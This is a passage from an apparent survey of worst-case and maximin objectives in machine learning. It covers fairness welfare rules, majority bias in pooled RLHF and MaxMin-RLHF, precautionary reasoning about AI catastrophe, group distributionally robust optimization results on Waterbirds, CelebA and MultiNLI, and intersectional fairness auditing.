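In one example from Heidari and colleagues, model A gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality favours A, but Heidari and colleagues favour D because four people gain substantially and one loses very little. Maximin would also choose A. The power mean ranks A above D only when its exponent is about −64 or lower.

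Heidari and colleagues tested their method on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They assigned a benefit of 1 to a correct prediction, 0 to an undeserved unfavourable one and 1.5 to an undeserved favourable one. Raising τ lowered accuracy but reduced inequality and the gaps in error rates between racial groups. The gap in wrongly unfavourable predictions disappeared only when everyone received a prediction at least as good as they deserved. Maximising welfare alone would mean giving everyone a favourable prediction, because the welfare formula covers only the people being judged, and possible victims of crime are considered only through the accuracy requirement.

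A welfare rule can also conflict with the usual fairness metrics. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) imagine two groups of equal size and an algorithm whose only input is the patient's group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other need treatment. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives the right decision to 80% of each. Equalized odds requires treating the same share of both groups, which lowers average accuracy to 50%. Someone behind the veil who doesn't know their group would therefore reject equalized odds, and the more they disliked inequality between groups, the worse equalized odds would be for them.

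This is a good argument against equalized odds only if averages within groups are enough. Under the welfare rule, nobody in the second group who needs treatment gets it. Liang and Lu's formula includes those patients' losses but averages them with the gains of healthy members of the same group who avoid unnecessary treatment.

### Justice and uncertainty

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) distinguishes two arguments for minimax training. The first is that the worst-off have the strongest claim to improvement. The second is that engineers don't know which people the system will serve, and a low loss for the worst group guarantees a low average loss for any mix of the groups.

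Cousins presents maximin as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then puts the designer in its worst position. Limiting the opponent's choices produces milder rules, including the ordinary average. In the earlier public agency example, system X made errors on 1% of group A and 20% of group B, while Y made errors on 4% and 5%. If group B could make up anything from 10% to 30% of users, the opponent would choose 30%, which gives X an average error of 6.7% and Y 4.3%. An engineer who worries about uncertainty should therefore choose Y. If the engineer knows that group B makes up exactly 10%, X has the lower average error, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off would still choose Y.

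### Why pooled ratings favour the majority

The same dispute arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model against it.

Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer answer A, and it serves the other 20% badly. The figures are utilities from 0 to 1.

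| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person in the 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each person in the 20% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 0.5 |

Harsanyi and Rawls would both choose B. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so pooling comparisons can leave the minority worse off and still not maximise average utility.

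People's inconsistency reveals something about the strength of their preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, which most of this research uses, a person with utilities u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 10, the majority choose A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins 58% of all comparisons. With β = 2, the majority's weak preference leads them to choose A only 55% of the time, and A wins just 47%. The pooled result switches from B to A at a β of about 5.

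Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far a training method can fall short of the best average utility. They call the ratio between the best possible average and the one achieved the method's distortion. If each person supplies one comparison, they proved that every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Nash learning isn't a remedy for the 20%, however. When there are only two answers, it also picks whichever wins more comparisons.

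*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with that study, is more favourable to RLHF. It found that RLHF can come close to the best possible average utility if the answers people rate resemble those the model produced before RLHF. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This answers much of the utilitarian complaint against RLHF but not the Rawlsian one, because a high average may still leave a minority badly served.

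*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same expected effect on welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. As raters become more consistent, the worst case for such a model is a majority with a weak preference and a minority with a strong opposite one, as in the table. This pattern did not generally arise in the paper's data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The majority is also only a majority of raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't represent society's preferences.

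### Maximin in preference training

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed a maximin alternative. They proved a lower bound on the mismatch between a pooled reward model and a group's own preferences. The bound rises as the group's share of raters shrinks or its preferences become more distinctive. Their method groups raters by which of several reward models best explains each person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. At each step of training the language model, it then finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

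In a test with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on the pooled preferences produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. The two groups' preferences were compatible, so this was a fairly easy case.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters and judging the results. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, the pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. For the minority, answers from the language model trained with this reward model beat the original model's 45% of the time, compared with 60% under MaxMin-RLHF. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Pooled training on equal numbers scored 52%, so about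 half of the gain may come from balanced data. The test also used only 50 prompts.

Harsanyi objected that maximin can impose large losses on the majority. If the 80% have utilities of 0.9 for A and 0.45 for B, and the 20% have 0.35 and 0.45, maximin selects B, which halves the majority's utility to give the minority a gain of 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined a similar trade-off in the preferences of 2,387 people over language model answers. Some people did worse under pooled RLHF than if the model had chosen at random, and this happened even when the researchers maximised total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented losses below that level but lowered the average, because protecting a small number of people reduced the welfare of the rest. Maximin sets this minimum as high as possible.

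Maximin also requires comparing different groups' rewards, which can't be done from pairwise choices alone. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model doesn't change its predictions, but it can change which group appears worst off. A developer must choose a common scale, and whom the method protects depends partly on that choice.

Later work has tried to fix some of these problems. *SharedRep-RLHF (2025)* questions whether MaxMin-RLHF still protects a minority when few of its members provide ratings, and proposes learning features the groups share. *MPO (2025)* also cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and combines groups' preferences in a later processing step.

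It is better to give people different answers where possible. In the original 80/20 case, giving A to the majority and B to the minority raises average utility to 0.66, higher than giving everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this with overlapping groups, using one comparison per person. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the group with the worst result had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This approach requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it can't resolve a dispute over a shared decision, such as who receives a kidney.

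Some preferences may not deserve equal weight. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws (2026)* argues that developers should set non-negotiable standards that rule out many actual human preferences, and accommodate different values only within those standards. The problem is more pressing under maximin because, without such standards, a small group satisfied only by answers that demean other people could determine the model's behaviour.

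### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose between such principles. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer-controlled players and an AI assistant. The four positions in the group ranged from severely disadvantaged to very productive, and the researchers assigned them at random.

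Participants could tell the assistant to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already productive. Some chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning their own position, and others chose afterwards. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 2.6 and 2.2. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would turn an even split into 72% to 28%. Two smaller studies found larger but less precise effects, and in one of them participants knew the other players were bots.

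The researchers then moved people to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

These results seem to support Rawls over Harsanyi, since someone who wanted the largest expected harvest would have told the assistant to maximise the total. But participants couldn't choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum, the most popular rule in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no statistically significant effect. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may therefore have influenced people's choices, although a study of 235 people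 could easily miss a moderate effect.

Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that concern for fairness mattered more than attitudes to risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while risk attitudes accounted for 6.5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying their choices. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that the results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

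### Maximin for catastrophes

Safety researchers face a different choice, in which the worst outcome may never happen. Under the strong precautionary principle, people must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm they can't rule out. Critics object that the principle would forbid almost everything, including many precautions, since precautions can have disastrous results too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered with a limited version in 2006. According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), he presented it as a Rawlsian core precautionary principle for possible catastrophes. It applies Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, which concern unknown probabilities, the value of further gains and unacceptable outcomes. Hopster notes that Gardiner also restricts the principle to "realistic outcomes", so it does not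 require guarding against every imaginable disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the US office that reviews federal regulations, is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that maximin is generally a terrible rule for regulators because following it would probably reduce well-being. It would support spending $50 billion to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, even though the expected benefit is only $10 billion. Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst case can make sense when the danger is so likely or so severe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it. He also thinks maximin may be reasonable when regulators can't assign probabilities or when extreme outcomes are unusually likely, but he worries about precautions that are very expensive or give up very large gains. For example, blocking a new technology to avoid a small chance of disaster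 may also give up a small chance of a "miracle".

AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions better than others. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable. Analysts have no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a probability, although they can use past data for familiar dangers such as computer crime. Researchers still dispute whether takeover is realistic, partly because they disagree about how often training produces a misaligned system.

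The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may think the present world is good enough to do without advanced AI, but someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure has reason to disagree. The condition is easier to meet for a short delay, which would sacrifice less than a permanent ban.

For maximin to favour caution, caution must also guarantee an acceptable result. If one country stops developing AI, others may continue, so extinction could remain possible whatever that country does. Every option would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin couldn't choose between them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's alternative, maxipok, avoids this tie by favouring the option with the highest probability of an acceptable outcome.

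Gardiner's principle therefore supports particular precautions better than it supports a general ban on AI. Suppose a developer can't estimate whether a new model would help people make biological weapons, and safer models already provide most of its benefits. Keeping the model private for more testing would sacrifice few benefits and leave an acceptable alternative. The argument for waiting would be weaker if the new model could save many lives immediately.

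### A group of people and a state of the world

Fairness and safety research can use the same mathematics, but fairness researchers usually apply maximin to groups of people, while safety researchers usually apply it to states of the world. Rawls distinguished these two kinds of maximin, which can lead to opposite policies.

Suppose that under one policy, ten known people out of 100 are certain to lose their livelihoods. Under another, there is a 10% chance that all 100 lose theirs and a 90% chance that nobody does. Both policies have an expected loss of ten livelihoods. Someone concerned with the worst possible outcome would choose the first policy, because at most ten people lose their livelihoods. Someone concerned with the person who has the worst prospects would choose the second, which replaces certain loss for ten people with a 10% risk for everyone.

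Safety measures can create this conflict. To prevent a terrorist attack, a developer might block all detailed questions about pathogens. Doctors in poorly staffed clinics would lose a useful source of advice, and their patients might already be among the worst-off. The two concerns conflict less when a disaster would harm poor people most, or when it would kill everyone.

Not all arguments for maximin carry over between AI fairness and AI safety. In fairness research, one can object that benefits to one group don't compensate another group for its losses. That objection is weaker when everyone faces the same gamble, because each person who might lose also had a chance to gain. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies pessimism when probabilities are unclear and a general aversion to risk as two other grounds for focusing on bad scenarios. Better probability estimates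 could remove the first of these grounds for applying maximin to AI catastrophes, but they would not affect the claim that a group already suffering harm should come first.

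## Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a general training method for protecting the worst-off of several known groups. It is useful both to robustness researchers, who want a system that keeps working when the mix of cases changes, and to fairness researchers, who want one that works for the group it serves worst.

### From many distributions to one group

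Ordinary training assumes a single distribution P. DRO replaces it with a set 𝒬 of distributions that the system might face, and solves

minimise, over f in F, the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a company deciding how much stock to hold. Its records contain few periods of high demand, but running out during one can be extremely costly. Planning for the worst distribution in 𝒬 protects the company if such periods turn out to be more common than in its records.

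The result depends heavily on 𝒬. Engineers often include every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that this can make a model too pessimistic, because it prepares for distributions that nobody is likely to meet. Group DRO uses a smaller set. If the data come from m known groups with distributions P₁ to Pₘ, then 𝒬 contains every mixture

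Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₘPₘ,

where no weight q is negative and the weights sum to 1.

There are infinitely many mixtures, but a single group is always as bad as any of them. Let R₁ to Rₘ be the groups' expected losses and R* the highest of these. Then

q₁R₁ + … + qₘRₘ ≤ (q₁ + … + qₘ) × R* = R*,

and putting all the weight on the group whose loss is R* gives exactly R*. Minimising the worst expected loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the loss of the worst group.

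### The training algorithm

The obvious approach is to find the worst group at each step and train on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own version keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
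2. Compute the model's loss L on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηL), where η is a small positive number.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and η is 0.1. The algorithm draws an example from group 4, on which the model has a loss of 2. The weight of group 4 becomes

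0.25 × e^(0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.305.

The four weights now sum to 1.055. Dividing by this sum gives group 4 a weight of 0.289 and each of the others 0.237. If the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in some parameter of the model, and the learning rate is 0.01, the algorithm lowers that parameter by

0.01 × 0.289 × 3 ≈ 0.0087.

One step changes the weights little, but the effect builds up. If the loss stayed at 2 in group 4 and at 0.1 in the other groups, group 4 would have 69% of the weight after ten draws from each group. In practice, the loss in group 4 falls as the group's weight grows, so the weights shift more slowly.

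Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them comes from experiments.

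### Tests on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer.

| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from dark hair | The person's gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
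| MultiNLI | Decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never", which often go with contradiction | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that contain such a word but follow from the first |

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land. Those 56 images make up only 1.2% of the training data, so they hardly affect average accuracy.

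The researchers trained models with standard settings until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. On new Waterbirds images, the ERM model was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on the worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO produced similar results and did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

The results changed when they added strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used a much larger penalty than usual on the size of the model's parameters and, in separate experiments, stopped training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data. The stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI.

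| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, fully trained | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy stayed high under group DRO, though with early stopping it was one to three points below ERM's.

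The contrast between 84.6% and 21.3% exaggerates the benefit, because the strong penalty made ERM perform much worse than it did without one. A model that can't fit all its training examples must get some wrong, and under ERM those errors fall disproportionately on the small group. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The early-stopping figure of 6.7% comes from a model trained for only one pass through the data. A fairer comparison is with the best ERM model in the table, which group DRO beats by about 25 points on Waterbirds. The figures come from ResNet-50 and BERT, an image network and a language model from the 2010s, and are a weak guide to the accuracy of current models.

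### Why zero training loss makes the objectives coincide

Group DRO failed without regularization because a model with zero training loss is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Losses can't be negative, so if a model's average training loss is ε, a group that makes up a share p of the training data can have an average loss of at most ε/p. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this limit is about 86ε. As ε approaches zero, every group's training loss does too, including the highest. Changing the group weights then has no effect, because the weighted losses are all zero.

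Error rates still differ between groups on new data. A large network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise such birds in general. Group DRO responds only to training loss, so it doesn't correct this. Regularization makes memorising harder, so the model has to trade errors in one group against errors in another, and the group weights then affect that trade-off.

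Some of the problem remained even with the strong penalty. For the smallest Waterbirds group, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added

C / √n

to each group's training loss, where n is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Training then works harder on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose by another 5.9 points, which cut the error rate by more than a third. On CelebA, where the groups differed less, it rose by 1.1 points.

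### Simpler rivals

An engineer could instead give small groups more weight from the start, but weights based on size don't reflect how hard a group is to learn. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, the results were slightly worse than group DRO's on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI they were worse than ERM's, because training overemphasised the rare group and the model did badly on others.

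For convex losses, group DRO's solution is always also optimal under some fixed weighting of the data, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which group DRO's solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.

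Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made a stronger challenge. They discarded training examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They also added a fourth data set, CivilComments, in which models classify online comments as toxic or not. Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings and ran each five times.

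| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Discarding data was also about seven times faster. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO did better on MultiNLI because the misleading words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so balancing the groups throws away a lot of useful data to remove a mild problem. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) offers a partial theory of why discarding data helps, finding that the worst-group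 accuracy of linear classifiers depends heavily on the extreme examples in the data.

ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for their fully trained model. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the training settings. Idrissi and colleagues picked the settings and stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate sample with group labels. When they picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four data sets fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. ERM tuned for the worst group did better (73.5%) than group DRO tuned for the average (65.6%). An engineer with only a few group labels should use them first for checking and choosing models.

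In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used a small labelled sample in another way, to retrain only a network's last layer. A network they trained on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images but 93.7% when the birds were shown against a plain grey background. A network trained without any birds in the wrong habitat scored 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background when bird and background conflicted.

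A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers detect into a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small sample with equal numbers from each group. This takes little computation and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% in the group DRO results they cite. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 74.7% with last-layer retraining and 77.7% with group DRO. The two methods were within a percentage point of each other on CelebA and CivilComments.

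The Waterbirds comparison gives last-layer retraining a slight advantage, because Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on validation images, while group DRO used those images only to choose settings. Half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. But *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that the technique can improve performance on the worst group even when the extra data are as unbalanced as the training data. The researchers tested one explanation for this, and their experiments didn't support it.

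These results weaken the case for group DRO as an algorithm more than the case for its objective. The rival methods are also meant to improve worst-group accuracy, and in these comparisons engineers used group labels to choose the final model. When simple balancing works as well, it is usually the better choice.

### Privacy

Group labels often record sensitive facts, so engineers may want to protect privacy as well as performance on the worst group. The standard approach is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about whether a particular record was in its training data. During training, engineers cap each example's influence and add random noise.

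Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, point out that the cap on each example's influence can undo the extra weight a small group receives. Suppose the cap is 1 and every example would have an influence of 0.8 before weighting. Group DRO multiplies this by 5 for a minority example and by 0.5 for a majority one, giving 4 and 0.4. The cap cuts the 4 to 1, so the minority example has 2.5 times as much influence as the majority one instead of ten times.

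Cairney-Leeming and colleagues draw more examples from the groups with high losses, without changing the weight of each example. More frequent draws from a small group reveal more about its members, so the method also adjusts the cap for each group to keep the privacy guarantee constant. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods achieved, with no loss of average accuracy. However, privacy still restricts how much a very small group can influence the model in total, and the guarantee covers a person's features and outcome but not their group membership.

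### Uncertain groups

Group DRO assumes that the training data represent each group accurately and that the engineer has defined the groups correctly. The smallest group in the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training photographs, which can't represent all such birds. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within that group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably.

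Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, deal with this by adding a second worst case inside each group:

minimise, over f, the maximum, over all groups g and all distributions P within a distance ε_g of group g's data, of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The engineer can choose a larger distance ε_g for a group with little or unreliable data. This brings back some of the pessimism that group DRO was meant to avoid, because training must again account for distributions that may never occur. There is also no formula for how large ε_g should be.

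Mistakes in defining the groups may matter less. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels, such as whether the person was smiling. Combined with hair colour, these labels produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained on them reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, below the 86.7% it had reached with the right labels but far above ERM's 37.8%. Lipstick is closely related to gender, however, and a label unrelated to gender would presumably have helped much less.

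### Changing proportions

The protection that group DRO gives against a changing population follows from a short calculation. When the groups' shares change but people within each group stay the same, the average loss changes by

the sum, over all groups g, of (new share of g − old share of g) × R_g.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses this relationship to bound the effect of a shift by its size and by the range of the group losses. A change in group shares would therefore have no effect if all groups had the same loss. In the earlier public agency example, when group B grows from 10% to 30% of users, the overall error rate rises by 3.8 points for system X but only 0.2 for system Y, whose error rates in the two groups are nearly equal.

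*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation with two data sources. As the first source's share of the training data varied from 10% to 90%, ERM's worst-case loss changed, while group DRO's stayed stable. A modified version of group DRO did better still by using unlabelled data from the place where the model would be used.

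In medicine, group proportions change as doctors order different tests. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by which tests they have had, which exposes a weakness in the group DRO objective. Suppose patients with few tests have a loss of 0.60, and no model could get it below 0.58 with so little information. Patients with many tests have a loss of 0.40, which a better model could reduce to 0.20. Group DRO concentrates on the patients with few tests because their loss is higher, even though it can reduce that loss by at most 0.02, and neglects a possible reduction of 0.20 for the others.

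Their method instead minimises the highest excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for it. They report that, in the best cases, this reduced the worst excess loss by 95% and the worst ordinary loss by 79% compared with other methods. Excess loss is a sensible target for an engineer limited to the available data. But it can make a bad situation look acceptable, because a group of patients can have zero excess loss and still get poor predictions if nobody ordered the tests they needed.

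### Large pretrained models

Engineers now usually start from a large model pretrained on broad data, but more scale doesn't seem to make worst-group training unnecessary. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues this for models that connect images and text. It measures worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on UrbanCars, a harder dataset in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model about the type of car.

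*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to training language models on mathematics problems. In a small test, a standard method solved 33.9% of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt, and a simple form of group DRO solved 37.7%. The simple form had put most of its weight on about 12 groups, apparently because its estimates were noisy. A corrected version spread the weight over about 24 groups and solved 39.6%.

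The groups in this work are often categories of data, such as kinds of mathematics problem, rather than groups of people. A model that improves on its worst kind of problem becomes more reliable, but not necessarily fairer. *RobustDebias* (2026) comes closer to fairness by using DRO to reduce bias in language models, treating sentences about gender and sentences about religion as separate groups. But these groups are defined by what a sentence mentions, and a biased output could harm people who neither wrote nor read such sentences.

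### What the shared objective leaves out

The same formula serves both communities. Optimizing for robustness to changing group proportions also improves the result for the worst-off group, and vice versa. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses that include making language models robust to changes of topic and reducing gaps between groups of patients. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues equate worst-group accuracy with Rawls's max-min criterion, though Rawls compared primary goods, not error rates.

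Group DRO is much less useful to AI safety researchers. A group's loss is an average over cases as they normally occur in that group, so mixing groups can't make an input common if it is rare in every group. If a disastrous input makes up one in 100 million requests in every group, it makes up one in 100 million under every mixture too, but an attacker can send it every time. Group DRO therefore neither protects against attackers nor steers training towards rare catastrophes. Engineers would need a different set 𝒬, such as one based on the altered inputs used in adversarial training, and would have to know roughly what to look for.

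The guarantee also does not cover people outside the listed groups, or a smaller group within one of them. Listing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and a data set the size of Waterbirds would average fewer than five examples per group.

Group DRO treats the outputs y in the data as correct, so it can't fix a badly chosen target, such as the healthcare costs predicted by the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. Its weights determine whose prediction errors count most, but they don't change which quantity the system is trained to predict.

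## Finding harmed groups that nobody has labelled

Every worst-group result, including those of group DRO, depends on the choice of groups. A system can have a worst-group accuracy of 95% on the listed groups and still be right only 60% of the time for a group that isn't listed. Some researchers therefore use algorithms to search for badly served groups, while others try to protect every group above a certain size without identifying any. Neither approach can protect everyone, and with both, chance or bad data can look like harm.

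### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses "fairness gerrymandering" to describe a system that looks fair on each listed group but treats people in some combination of those groups badly. In the paper's example, race and sex each divide the population in half, and the system approves only Black men and white women.

| Share approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
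|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system refuses every Black woman and every white man, but someone who checked race and sex separately would find perfect demographic parity. If half the people in each combination of race and sex qualify, the system also passes a check for equal opportunity by race or by sex. Crenshaw's work on intersectionality identified this problem in discrimination law. It can arise by accident, because training that penalises only the gaps by race and by sex does not prevent it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods often satisfy tests on single attributes while leaving substantial gaps for combinations.

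The obvious remedy is to check the combinations too, but this is feasible only with few attributes. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 10¹⁹ groups to check.

An auditor also cannot demand fairness for every possible set of people. One such set is everyone the system gets wrong, which has an error rate of 100%, so any imperfect system would fail. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define, such as a combination of protected attributes or a weighted sum of those attributes above some cutoff.

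### The learner and the auditor

For demographic parity, Kearns and colleagues require that

(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ, for every group g that the rules can define.

With γ = 0.01, the approval rate of a group with 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points. A group with 1% of the population or less gets no protection. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups.

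They train a system to meet the requirement through a game between two algorithms. The learner looks for a classifier with few errors, and the auditor looks for the group with the largest violation. If that violation exceeds γ, the learner incurs a penalty for it in later rounds. In the version they tested, each algorithm responds to the average of the other's past moves. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds, so two identical applicants could get different decisions.

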